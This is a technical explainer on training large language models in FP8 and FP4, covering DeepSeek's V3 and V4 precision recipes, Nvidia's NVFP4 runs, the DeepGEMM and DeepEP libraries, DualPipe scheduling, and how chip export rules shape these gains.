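The recipe also reduces memory use and traffic. The backward pass uses many activations from the forward pass, and DeepSeek stored most of these in FP8. It used a custom 12-bit format for the values entering the layer after attention because they are more sensitive. In all-to-all communication, DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so a value's round trip in the forward pass takes three bytes instead of four, not counting the scales.

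### How DeepSeek validated it

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two smaller MoE models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens. Each model's FP8 loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of its BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal random variation between runs.

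DeepSeek didn't repeat the full V3 run in BF16, and the longest comparison covered only 9% as many tokens as that run. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without an irrecoverable loss spike, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. This rules out a breakdown in training, but it doesn't show whether V3 ended up slightly worse than it would have in BF16.

Other laboratories have found similar differences over shorter runs. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss 0.29% higher in FP8 than in BF16 for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. Even a small penalty offsets some of the speed gain, because the BF16 run would have reached the same loss on slightly fewer tokens.

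### What DeepGEMM contained

In 2025 DeepSeek published the matrix-multiplication part of its recipe as *DeepGEMM*, a free library by Chenggang Zhao and three colleagues. GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication. The first version ran only on Hopper chips, and its core was a single kernel of about 300 lines. On an H800 it reached up to 1,358 TFLOP/s, or 69% of the FP8 peak. In April 2025 a later version raised this to 1,550 TFLOP/s, or 78% of the peak.

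DeepSeek compared the first version with its own earlier, carefully optimised kernels. The new code was 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast for the large matrices typical of training. The largest speedup, 2.7 times, was on a small matrix of the kind used when a model generates text.

Some of these gains came from fitting the code to the chip. An H800 has 132 processors, and cutting a certain matrix into blocks 128 columns wide keeps only 112 of them busy. Narrowing the blocks to 112 columns raises that to 128. DeepSeek also found that changing two control bits in a series of compiled instructions let the work of the tensor cores and CUDA cores overlap better, which sped up some cases by more than 10%. Nvidia's compiler has made the same change automatically since version 12.9, so Nvidia customers now get it without DeepSeek's code.

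DeepGEMM was far from a complete training system. It had no kernels for the weight corrections, one of the three multiplications in training, until DeepSeek added them in May 2025. Users still have to write their own code to convert numbers to FP8 and to transpose matrices (swap their rows and columns), which is much of the difficulty. The tiles run along each token in the forward pass, but the weight corrections need tiles that run across tokens, so the software must regroup and rescale the same data. Wang and colleagues, from the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab, point out that DeepSeek never fully released the training framework around these kernels. They count up to 12 conversions in one forward and backward pass through an MoE layer, based on DeepSeek's descriptions.

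### From faster multiplication to a faster run

Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication doesn't double the speed of training, because the rest of each step takes as long as before. If multiplication takes a fraction f of the step and becomes k times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose multiplication takes 70% of the time in a training step, and FP8 makes it twice as fast. The step then takes 30% + 35% = 65% of its original time, so training is 1.54 times as fast. If converting numbers to FP8 adds 10% of the original step time, the speed-up drops to 1.33. If, in addition, multiplication is only 1.5 times as fast, the speed-up drops to 1.15.

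DeepSeek hasn't published how fast V3 would have trained in BF16, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The V3 cluster averaged 385 TFLOP/s per chip, about 340 of which came from the parts that ran in FP8. DeepGEMM's kernels for experts reach around 1,200 TFLOP/s on large batches. At that rate, FP8 multiplication took about 28% of each step. In BF16 it would have taken twice as long, making the whole step 1.28 times as long. This estimate ignores the time spent converting numbers to FP8, which would lower the gain, and the savings in memory and traffic, which would raise it.

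The speedup also depends on the size of the matrices. *TorchAO* (2025) timed the forward and backward passes of a linear layer on an H100 in FP8 and BF16. With 1,024 tokens and a 2,048×2,048 weight matrix, FP8 ran at 0.74 times the speed of BF16, because conversion took more time than the faster arithmetic saved. With 4,096 tokens and a 16,384×16,384 matrix, FP8 was 1.47 times as fast. An MoE model splits its work into many smaller matrices. At the tested sizes closest to V3's experts, with 4,096 tokens, FP8 was about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

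### Measured speed-ups

Dense models have shown some of the larger gains in actual training. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model from Swiss universities, says throughput rose 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip, when an 8-billion-parameter model was switched to FP8 partway through training. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports 7% to 22% less training time for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A 22% cut in time should mean 28% more throughput, but the paper's largest reported throughput gain is 19%.

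Reported gains are smaller for large MoE models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports 15% higher MFU than in BF16 for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Wang and colleagues trained a model of V3's design on 256 Hopper chips. They first used the FP8 recipe in Nvidia's Transformer Engine library, which converts numbers to FP8 just before each multiplication and back afterwards. This ranged from 4% slower to 3% faster than BF16, depending on how they spread the experts over the chips. They then kept the data in FP8 through most of the layer and merged the remaining conversions with neighbouring operations, which cut the number of conversions from 12 to two. This version was 6% to 16% faster than BF16. The 21% gain in the paper's abstract is relative to Nvidia's recipe.

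Zhang and colleagues, from the same institute, later got much the same result with Nvidia's recipe. The recipe was 3% faster than BF16 on the 671-billion-parameter model and 5% to 6% slower on a 236-billion-parameter model.

| Model | FP8 method | Speed relative to BF16 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, dense | One scale per matrix | 1.26 | *Apertus* |
| Ling-1T, MoE | Fine-grained scales | 1.15 (from MFU) | *Every Activation Boosted* |
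| 671B, MoE | Nvidia's block recipe | 0.96 to 1.03 | Wang and colleagues |
| 671B, MoE | Few conversions | 1.06 to 1.16 | Wang and colleagues |
| 671B, MoE | Nvidia's block recipe | 1.03 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 236B, MoE | Nvidia's block recipe | 0.94 to 0.95 | Zhang and colleagues |

The Zhejiang Lab figures probably understate what DeepSeek achieved. Nvidia's recipe leaves all-to-all traffic in higher precision, and Wang and colleagues switched off the overlap between communication and computation to isolate the effect of the arithmetic. Both papers also use Nvidia's recipe as the baseline for their own improvements, which gives the researchers little reason to tune it. Still, the papers show that a laboratory can't expect a 1.5-fold gain from the FP8 multiplication kernels alone.

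Converting between number formats also reduces the benefit of FP8 on other makers' chips. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found that FP8 made a training step only 1.15 times as fast on AMD's MI300A, although matrix multiplication got nearly the full speed-up. The FP8 version had to launch 1.65 times as many kernels. Its loss also stopped falling and finished as much as 36% above BF16's, but the FP8 settings were untuned.

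### Instability in long runs

FP8 training can seem to work for hundreds of billions of tokens and then fail. *Apertus* describes a run that switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01, which seemed harmless, but it rose substantially after another 300 billion tokens. The developers went back to the earlier checkpoint and finished the main run without FP8, giving up the 26% gain.

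*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) recounts a similar problem that Fishman and colleagues had seen in 2024, when their 7-billion-parameter models began to diverge after 200 billion tokens in FP8. They traced the problem to SwiGLU and added scaling factors to control its outliers. The *Apertus* developers later made FP8 training more stable by changing the order of the normalisation layers. *PowLU* replaces SwiGLU with a function whose output grows more slowly.

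Short validation runs are therefore weak evidence. The test by Zhang and colleagues used 160 billion tokens and would have ended before either failure appeared. Wang and colleagues stopped at 200 billion, with FP8 and BF16 losses almost identical. DeepSeek's tests ran several times longer. DeepSeek's method also differs from the one in *Apertus*, which gave each matrix a single scale and so was more exposed to outliers. The successful V3 run suggests that fine-grained scales solve much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also cite Mishra and colleagues (2025), whose 8-bit training used a separate scale for each small block of values and matched the convergence of BF16.

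Reinforcement learning seems to be more sensitive to low precision. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compared several setups in which a model generates practice answers and then learns from them. Generating the answers in FP8 while training in BF16 worked well. When training also used FP8, the model's answers suddenly became more random, typically after 100 steps, however finely the researchers divided the scales.

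They traced this to clipping, a safeguard that ignores a token once an update has changed its probability by more than a set amount. Rounding noise in FP8 pushes some tokens over that limit even though their true change is within it, so the model wrongly stops learning from them. Loosening the limit on one side prevented the surge but lowered the model's scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, reports no measurable quality loss from FP8 weights during this kind of training. For now, it is safer to generate answers in FP8 and train in BF16, which still speeds up a large part of the work.

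### Who benefits from FP8

Every Hopper chip has FP8 units, and the H800's are as fast as the H100's. FP8 multiplication therefore does not recover any performance lost to the export rules, and American laboratories with H100s can benefit from the same published kernels. Only the 8-bit dispatch recovers a little of the lost performance, because it sends less data over the H800's slowed links.

Nvidia's open training software, Megatron Core, makes the technique easy for others to use. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s per chip for V3's design on 1,024 H100s with block-scaled FP8. That is close to DeepSeek's 385 on H800s, although Nvidia and DeepSeek may count operations differently.

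Companies with newer chips can gain more from 8-bit training. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which China can't legally buy, supports an 8-bit format with one scale for every 32 values. Tao and colleagues explain that Blackwell's tensor cores take in the scales together with the numbers, and that Hopper has no instruction for this. Blackwell can do in hardware what DeepSeek had to do partly on the CUDA cores. Nvidia's software reached 1,048 TFLOP/s per chip on the Blackwell-based GB200, nearly three times its H100 figure, though part of the increase comes from faster memory and arithmetic.

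The H20 is a partial exception because its main weakness is arithmetic speed. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds on an H100 in BF16, with 70 spent on matrix multiplication and 30 on work limited by memory and links. The H20 has similar memory and links but only 15% of the arithmetic speed, so the same step takes about 500 milliseconds. If FP8 doubles the speed of multiplication, the step takes 65 milliseconds on the H100 and about 264 on the H20. The H20 becomes 1.9 times as fast as before and the H100 1.5 times, which narrows the H100's lead from about 5 times to about 4. These figures assume the 70/30 split, and a measured run would probably show smaller gains on both chips.

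Owners of A100s and A800s get none of this speed, because the Ampere generation has no FP8 units. These owners can store values in 8 bits to save memory, but the chip has to convert the values to a longer format before multiplying them.

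## Four-bit training, and chips without 8-bit floating point

Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4). According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's paper on training with FP4, the format runs twice as fast as FP8 on the GB200 and three times as fast on the newer GB300. FP4 values also take up about half as much memory as FP8 values. Hopper chips such as the H800 have no FP4 units, and Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C have neither FP4 nor FP8 units. Developers who own those chips have to use substitutes, some of which save memory but not time.

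### Block-scaled formats

An FP4 number has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. A 5 has to become 4 or 6, an error of 20%, compared with at most 6% in E4M3. Four-bit training therefore depends even more than FP8 on giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Blackwell supports two formats that do this:

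| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per scale | 32 | 16 |
| Scale | A power of two | An E4M3 number |
| Extra scale for the whole matrix | No | Yes, in FP32 |
| Bits per value, with block scales | 4.25 | 4.5 |

NVFP4's scales fit the data more closely than MXFP4's. If the largest value in a block is 7.4, the ideal scale is 7.4 / 6 = 1.23. NVFP4 can store 1.25, so 7.4 becomes 7.5. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 2, so 7.4 becomes 8 and a value of 0.4 becomes zero. In NVFP4, that 0.4 would become 0.625, which is inaccurate but still nonzero.

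Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each of two four-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. Training in MXFP4 took 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

### How Nvidia stabilised training

Ordinary rounding loses small gradients. If a gradient value is 0.1 after scaling, rounding to FP4 always turns it into 0, and thousands of small corrections in the same direction disappear. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. This makes each correction noisier, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, because in the forward pass the extra noise does more harm than good.

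Outliers are the other main problem. A random Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours by multiplying the group by a matrix of positive and negative ones, scaled to preserve the group's overall size. With four values, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). If the software transforms both inputs of a matrix multiplication, the transforms cancel out:

(HG)ᵀ(HX) = GᵀHᵀHX = GᵀX

Here H is the transform, X holds the activations and G holds the error signals. The transform can also create outliers, since it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) back into (8, 0, 0, 0). Randomly flipping signs beforehand makes it unlikely that a regular pattern in the data will create outliers this way. Nvidia applies the transform to groups of 16 values, and only in the multiplication that computes weight corrections.

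Nvidia also gives each 16×16 block of weights a single scale, so the rounded weights are the same in the forward and backward passes. Otherwise the backward pass would compute corrections for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions.

Even with these measures, training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) into FP4. The company recommends leaving about 15% of these layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. It also keeps the parts that DeepSeek kept out of FP8, such as attention, in 16 or 32 bits.

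Rounded weights can also oscillate. If a weight's master copy lies near the boundary between two FP4 values, tiny updates flip the rounded weight back and forth. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD look for weights whose rounded version has moved more than four times as far as the master copy over 200 steps, and set the master copy of each to its current FP4 value. With this fix, a 20-billion-parameter MoE model needed 5% more training steps in MXFP4 than in BF16, down from 20%. But the run covered only about 2 billion tokens, and four-bit training often fails much later than that.

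### Results from long runs

In its main 2025 experiment, Nvidia used its 4-bit format, NVFP4, to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size memory. For most of the run, its loss was less than 1% above that of an FP8 version. The gap grew to slightly over 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (the size of each correction) fell. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise.

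The 2026 runs were larger. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia MoE model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, which the company trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. By the end, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero, and Nvidia believes FP4 rounding made such zeros more common. The company tried switching to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the benchmark scores didn't, so the final model used NVFP4 throughout.

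*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Estimated at six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute was 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice that of DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia believes this is the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 training run so far.

| Model | Format | Tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
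| 12B | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% at the end | Full FP8 run |
| 8B, improved recipe | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | Full BF16 run |
| 30B MoE, improved recipe | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | Full BF16 run |
| 550B MoE | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average | Short BF16 branches |
| 20B MoE (AMD) | MXFP4, simulated | 2 billion | 0.2% | Full BF16 run |

The figure for the 550-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16 and compared the losses, rather than training a BF16 version from the start. A short period of BF16 training may not undo all the effects of trillions of tokens in FP4. For the two earlier copies, the gap was still growing slightly when the test ended.

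The same run also diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a shortcut that added up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. It never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion. Switching everything to BF16 didn't fix it, so FP4 was probably not the immediate cause. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, immediately began lowering the learning rate, and limited the run to 20 trillion tokens.

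The two results with an improved recipe come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia. They replaced stochastic rounding with a less noisy method that is still right on average, and chose the scales more carefully. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 trained normally at first, then diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

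None of these results shows how much time FP4 saved. Nvidia's 2025 paper is about accuracy, and the AMD team hadn't optimised for speed. If the linear layers took half of an FP8 training step and 85% of their work moved to FP4, the step would be about 1.27 times as fast on a GB200 and 1.4 times on a GB300, ignoring conversion time.

The higher loss offsets some of this gain. In Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, a 0.4% gap would require roughly 14% more tokens and reduce the gain on the GB200 from 1.27 to about 1.1. A 0.8% gap would cancel it almost entirely. This ratio comes from one small model and may not hold for larger ones. Benchmark scores also worsened less than the loss did, so the calculation may be too pessimistic.

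### DeepSeek-V4's expert weights

In the Nvidia runs, the chips did arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. In quantisation-aware training, by contrast, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits but does the arithmetic in a longer format. The model learns to work with rounded weights, so it loses less quality when it later runs in 4 bits, but training is no faster.

DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training for V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it introduced FP4 during post-training, after the models had trained on at least 32 trillion tokens. It applied MXFP4 to the expert weights, which take up much of the memory, and to the indexer, a small component that selects which stored entries attention should read.

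For the experts, each training step works as follows:

1. The optimiser keeps the master weights in FP32.
2. The software rounds them to FP4 and then converts the result to FP8.
3. The chip does the forward and backward passes in FP8, using DeepSeek's existing FP8 code.
4. The software applies the corrections directly to the FP32 master weights, as if the rounding had not happened.

Converting FP4 to FP8 loses no precision, because the FP8 format, E4M3, has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb the scales of the smaller FP4 blocks. For example, an FP4 value of 3 with a relative scale of 4 becomes exactly 12 in FP8. This works only if the scales within each 128×128 block don't differ too much, and DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet this condition.

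The savings come when the model generates text, either for users or as practice answers in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then loads the real 4-bit weights, which take up less memory and reduce the amount of data read from HBM. If experts make up 1.5 trillion of the 1.6 trillion parameters, they need about 1.5 terabytes in FP8 and 0.8 in MXFP4. The arithmetic is no faster on existing chips. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that they multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations at the same peak speed as FP8 by FP8. Future hardware could in theory make this a third more efficient.

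In the indexer, DeepSeek stores, loads and multiplies the values in FP4. A change unrelated to FP4, shortening the indexer's scores from 32 to 16 bits, made the step that selects the highest-scoring entries twice as fast while still finding 99.7% of them.

By DeepSeek's own description, V4 is evidence only that a model can adapt to 4-bit expert weights late in training, which a laboratory can do without FP4 units. Some secondary accounts nevertheless describe V4's experts as trained in FP4. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a set of reading notes, concludes that FP4 is "viable for training", even though it describes FP4 storage with FP8 arithmetic.

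### Substitutes on older chips

The A100 and the Ascend 910C can multiply 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice their 16-bit speed, so INT8 is the only substitute that could save these chips as much arithmetic time as FP8 saves an H800. However, because integers are evenly spaced, INT8 represents the largest values more precisely than FP8 but loses the small ones. If a group's largest value is scaled to 127, anything smaller than 1/254 of it rounds to zero. In E4M3 the cut-off is around 1/450,000. INT8 therefore suits training poorly, since gradients include many small values.

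Agrusa and colleagues credit two methods, SwitchBack and JetFire, with making INT8 training of language models more practical. Such methods need many of the same precautions as FP8 training. But DeepSeek-V3 and the Nemotron models were all trained in floating point.

Storing numbers in 8 bits and multiplying them in 16 needs no special hardware, so an A100 owner could copy DeepSeek's method of keeping activations in FP8 between the forward and backward passes. Converting between formats adds work, but the method can still save time when memory or the links between chips limit speed.

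Huawei designed its own 8-bit floating-point format, HiF8. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) reports that training loss with HiF8 closely matched 16-bit training on four networks, including image models and a small language model. These networks were far smaller than V3. The experiments also simulated HiF8 on chips that didn't support it, so they tested accuracy but not speed.

| Method | Faster arithmetic? | Less memory? | Evidence from training |
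|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP4 | Yes, 2 to 3 times the FP8 peak | Yes | 550B model, 20 trillion tokens |
| FP4 weights, FP8 arithmetic | No | Mainly when generating text | DeepSeek-V4's post-training |
| INT8 arithmetic | Up to twice the 16-bit peak | Yes | Research methods such as JetFire |
| 8-bit storage, 16-bit arithmetic | No | Yes | DeepSeek-V3 stored activations in FP8 |
| Simulated HiF8 or FP4 | No | No | Accuracy tests only |

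AMD's MI300X has FP8 units but can only simulate FP4. In the AMD experiment, the software rounded numbers to MXFP4, then immediately expanded them to 16 or 32 bits for multiplication. This saves neither time nor memory bandwidth, but it lets researchers develop a four-bit training recipe before they have chips that support FP4 in hardware.

### Native FP4 and the compute gap

Huawei's researchers are doing the same for a 4-bit format called HiF4. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares it with MXFP4 and NVFP4 over 50 billion tokens of training. HiF4 was slightly more accurate than NVFP4 and used none of the stabilising measures that the other two needed. But the runs were too short to reveal the late failures that Agrusa and colleagues saw. The researchers also simulated all the arithmetic, because no chip supported HiF4 yet.

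The HiF4 study also found that stochastic rounding, which MXFP4 needs, makes HiF4 worse. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't simply apply Nvidia's published recipes to Huawei's format.

Huawei's Ascend 950 series would need more than a high peak speed for 4-bit training. Blackwell applies block scales inside its tensor cores and has instructions for stochastic rounding. A chip without these features could lose much of its FP4 speed to conversions, as Hopper did with FP8.

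AMD, like Nvidia, makes chips with FP4 support. Wang and colleagues at AMD use an instruction for stochastic rounding to FP4 on the company's newer CDNA4 chips, and *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) cites AMD's MI355X. But most of the evidence from long runs comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China can't legally buy.

This makes FP4 different from FP8, which the H800 ran as fast as the H100. If FP4 makes training 1.1 to 1.27 times as fast for companies with Blackwell chips and no faster for a lab on Hopper or Ascend, a tenfold compute gap becomes 11- to 13-fold. The export rules would not necessarily stop a chipmaker from adding FP4 to a chip designed for China. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, FP4 at four times the 16-bit speed would not raise the chip's rating.

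## Hiding and reducing communication between chips

Low-precision arithmetic shortens the computing part of a training step, so moving data between chips takes up a larger share of the step. Communication was already a problem on DeepSeek's H800s, whose slowed NVLink carries a nominal 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. To compensate, DeepSeek gave each eight-chip server eight InfiniBand cards, according to Zhao and colleagues. The network could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000.

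DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to cross InfiniBand. This explains the roughly 1:1 ratio of computation to communication in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The cost depends on whether a chip can do both at once:

- step time without overlap = computation + communication
- step time with perfect overlap = whichever of the two takes longer

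At a 1:1 ratio of computation time to communication time, a chip that computes first and then communicates takes twice as long per step as the computation alone. Overlapping the two can therefore at most double its speed. If communication takes longer than computation, overlap can't hide all of it, so the developer also has to reduce the amount of data sent between chips.

### Sending each token to at most four servers

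DeepSeek first reduced the traffic over InfiniBand, the slower of the two links. If a token's eight experts are on eight different servers, the token may have to cross InfiniBand eight times. If several of them share a server, it can cross once and travel the rest of the way over NVLink. V3's router therefore limits each token to four servers:

1. The router scores all 256 experts for the token. Each of the eight servers holds 32 of them.
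2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
4. It picks the token's eight experts from those four servers.

Even without the limit, eight experts picked at random would be on only about 5.3 different servers on average, so the limit cuts InfiniBand traffic by roughly a quarter on top of the savings from sending one copy per server. The limit also restricts which experts the router can combine, so DeepSeek had to build it into the model before training, whereas a faster kernel can be added at any time.

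DeepSeek also tried to shrink the results that experts send back, which V3 transmits in BF16. Zhao and colleagues describe an 8-bit format that stores the logarithm of each value. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it gave better accuracy than either FP8 format, and a 10-bit version came close to BF16. But converting to and from logarithms would have added 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek didn't use it.

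### DeepEP's two-stage transfer

DeepSeek's *DeepEP*, a free library the company released in 2025, carries out the all-to-all exchange. A token's round trip has four stages:

1. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each target server. It arrives at the chip in the same position as the sender, so the third chip in one server sends to the third chip in the other.
2. The receiving chip forwards the token over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts.
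3. The experts' results return over NVLink to the receiving chip, which adds them together.
4. That chip sends the sum back over InfiniBand, and the original chip adds up the sums from all the servers.

NVLink forwards earlier tokens while new ones arrive over InfiniBand. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, so it can deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. Across four servers, that makes about 13 experts per token, and V3 needs only eight.

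Moving data between chips uses some of each chip's processors. During V3's training, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors (15%) for this, which left fewer for arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to add a separate unit to move the data.

In tests with V3's training settings, H800s reached 153 to 158 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 43 to 58 over InfiniBand. The InfiniBand cards can carry only about 50, so the highest results probably include traffic that never left the server. According to the published notes on a later version, that version's own figures include such traffic.

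DeepSeek says the second version of its *DeepEP* uses four to six processors for training like V3's, compared with 24 in the first public version, and is at least as fast. This leaves 126 to 128 processors for arithmetic while communication is running, up to 19% more than the previous 108. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* describes a similar library, available to all Nvidia customers, that nearly saturates InfiniBand with about four processors on Hopper chips.

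### DualPipe

DeepEP makes communication faster, but the chip still sits idle while it waits for data unless it has other work to do. A single batch often provides none, because the experts can't start until their tokens arrive and the next layer can't start until the experts' results return. DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for pipeline parallelism, works on two small batches at once, one moving forward through the model and the other backward, so the chip can compute on one while the other's data is in transit.

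Suppose a chip has to run micro-batch 9 forward and micro-batch 4 backward. Neither depends on the other, so the chip can alternate between them:

1. It computes attention for micro-batch 9 while the links carry micro-batch 4's error signals to the experts.
2. It runs the experts' backward pass for micro-batch 4 while the links carry micro-batch 9's tokens to their experts.
3. It runs the experts' forward pass for micro-batch 9 while the links return micro-batch 4's error signals.
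4. It runs the backward pass of attention for micro-batch 4 while the links return micro-batch 9's results.

DeepSeek manually adjusted how many processors handle communication, and reports that this arrangement can completely hide both the all-to-all exchange and the transfers between pipeline stages.

DualPipe also reduces the time chips spend idle while the pipeline fills and drains. In the standard schedule, 1F1B (one forward, one backward), the last stage can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through all the others. ZB1P, an earlier "zero bubble" schedule, splits the backward pass in two. Each chip immediately sends the error signal to the previous stage, which is waiting for it, and computes the weight corrections later, when it would otherwise be idle. DualPipe does the same and also feeds in micro-batches from both ends of the pipeline.

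In the formulas below, PP is the number of pipeline stages. F is the time for a forward chunk (one micro-batch on one stage), and B is the time for a full backward chunk. W is the part of B spent computing weight corrections, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward chunk that overlap. The activation column shows how much memory intermediate results take up.

| Schedule | Idle time per step | Copies of parameters | Activation memory | Example, no communication | Example, 1:1 communication |
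|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 1 | PP | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 1 | PP | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 2 | PP + 1 | 14 | 24.5 |

Both examples assume 16 stages. Computation takes 1 unit of time for a forward chunk and 2 for a backward chunk, with half of the backward time spent on weight corrections. Without communication, F is 1, B is 2 and F&B is 3, and DualPipe has only slightly less idle time than ZB1P. If communication takes as long as computation, F rises to 2.5 and B to 3.5, but F&B stays at 3 because the pair's communication happens during its computation. DualPipe then has less than half of ZB1P's idle time.

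The measured V3 step broadly fits this description. Zhao and colleagues report that the step took 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent 14.0 running paired chunks and 2.1 idle. Most of the remaining time went to unpaired chunks, which have no second micro-batch to hide their traffic. Removing all the idle time would have made training only 12% faster.

DualPipe needs two copies of the parameters because each chip runs one stage for micro-batches that enter at the front of the pipeline and another for those that enter at the back. DeepSeek considered the extra memory acceptable, since spreading the experts over 64 chips leaves only a few on each. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) showed in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy is unnecessary. The schedule consists of two mirrored halves, so they kept one half and sent each micro-batch down the line of chips and back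 up. This slightly increases idle time and doubles the traffic between pipeline stages, though that traffic is small compared with the all-to-all traffic. DeepSeek adopted the idea as DualPipeV.

Such schedules are hard to program. University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) presents a training system that makes them programmable, because MoE training needs fine control over what each chip runs and when. DeepSeek still used an adjusted DualPipe for V4, whose new layer connections pass more data from one pipeline stage to the next. With this and other changes, those connections added only 6.7% to the time of an overlapped stage.

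### DeepSeek-V4's waves of experts

DualPipe pairs a forward pass with a backward pass, so it doesn't work when a model is generating text, which uses only forward passes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method that overlaps communication with computation inside a single MoE layer. The layer sends tokens out, runs two rounds of matrix multiplication and sends the results back. Comet, an earlier library from ByteDance, overlaps the outgoing transfer with the first round and the return transfer with the second. DeepSeek divides the work more finely by splitting the experts into small groups called waves.

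Suppose a chip holds 12 experts and handles them in three waves of four. It can start on the first wave as soon as the tokens for those four experts arrive. While it computes the second wave, the links bring in the third wave's tokens and send back the first wave's results. One fused kernel does all of this, so the chip doesn't have to stop between operations.

DeepSeek reports that the kernel is 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as other code on general inference workloads, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delays matter most, such as when a model writes practice answers for reinforcement learning. These figures don't cover pre-training. DeepSeek describes the comparison code only as "strong non-fused baselines." It tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips but gives one range for both, so the gain on Ascend alone is unclear. It published only the Nvidia version, under the name MegaMoE.

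The kernel can still speed up part of training. If a reinforcement learning run spends half its time generating answers, making that half 1.96 times as fast would make the whole run 1.32 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the same kernel as part of its inference system. Others have built fused kernels for training itself, such as UniEP, which *KOSMOS* (2026) cites.

*DeepSeek-V4* also gives the condition for hiding all of the communication:

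C / B ≤ computation / communication

C is the chip's peak speed and B is its bandwidth to other chips. In the larger version of V4, processing a token in one expert takes 6 × h × d operations, where h is how many numbers represent the token and d is the expert's inner width of 3,072. Sending the token to the expert and back takes 3 × h bytes of traffic, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The ratio of computing to traffic is 2 × d, or 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the traffic from about 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing.

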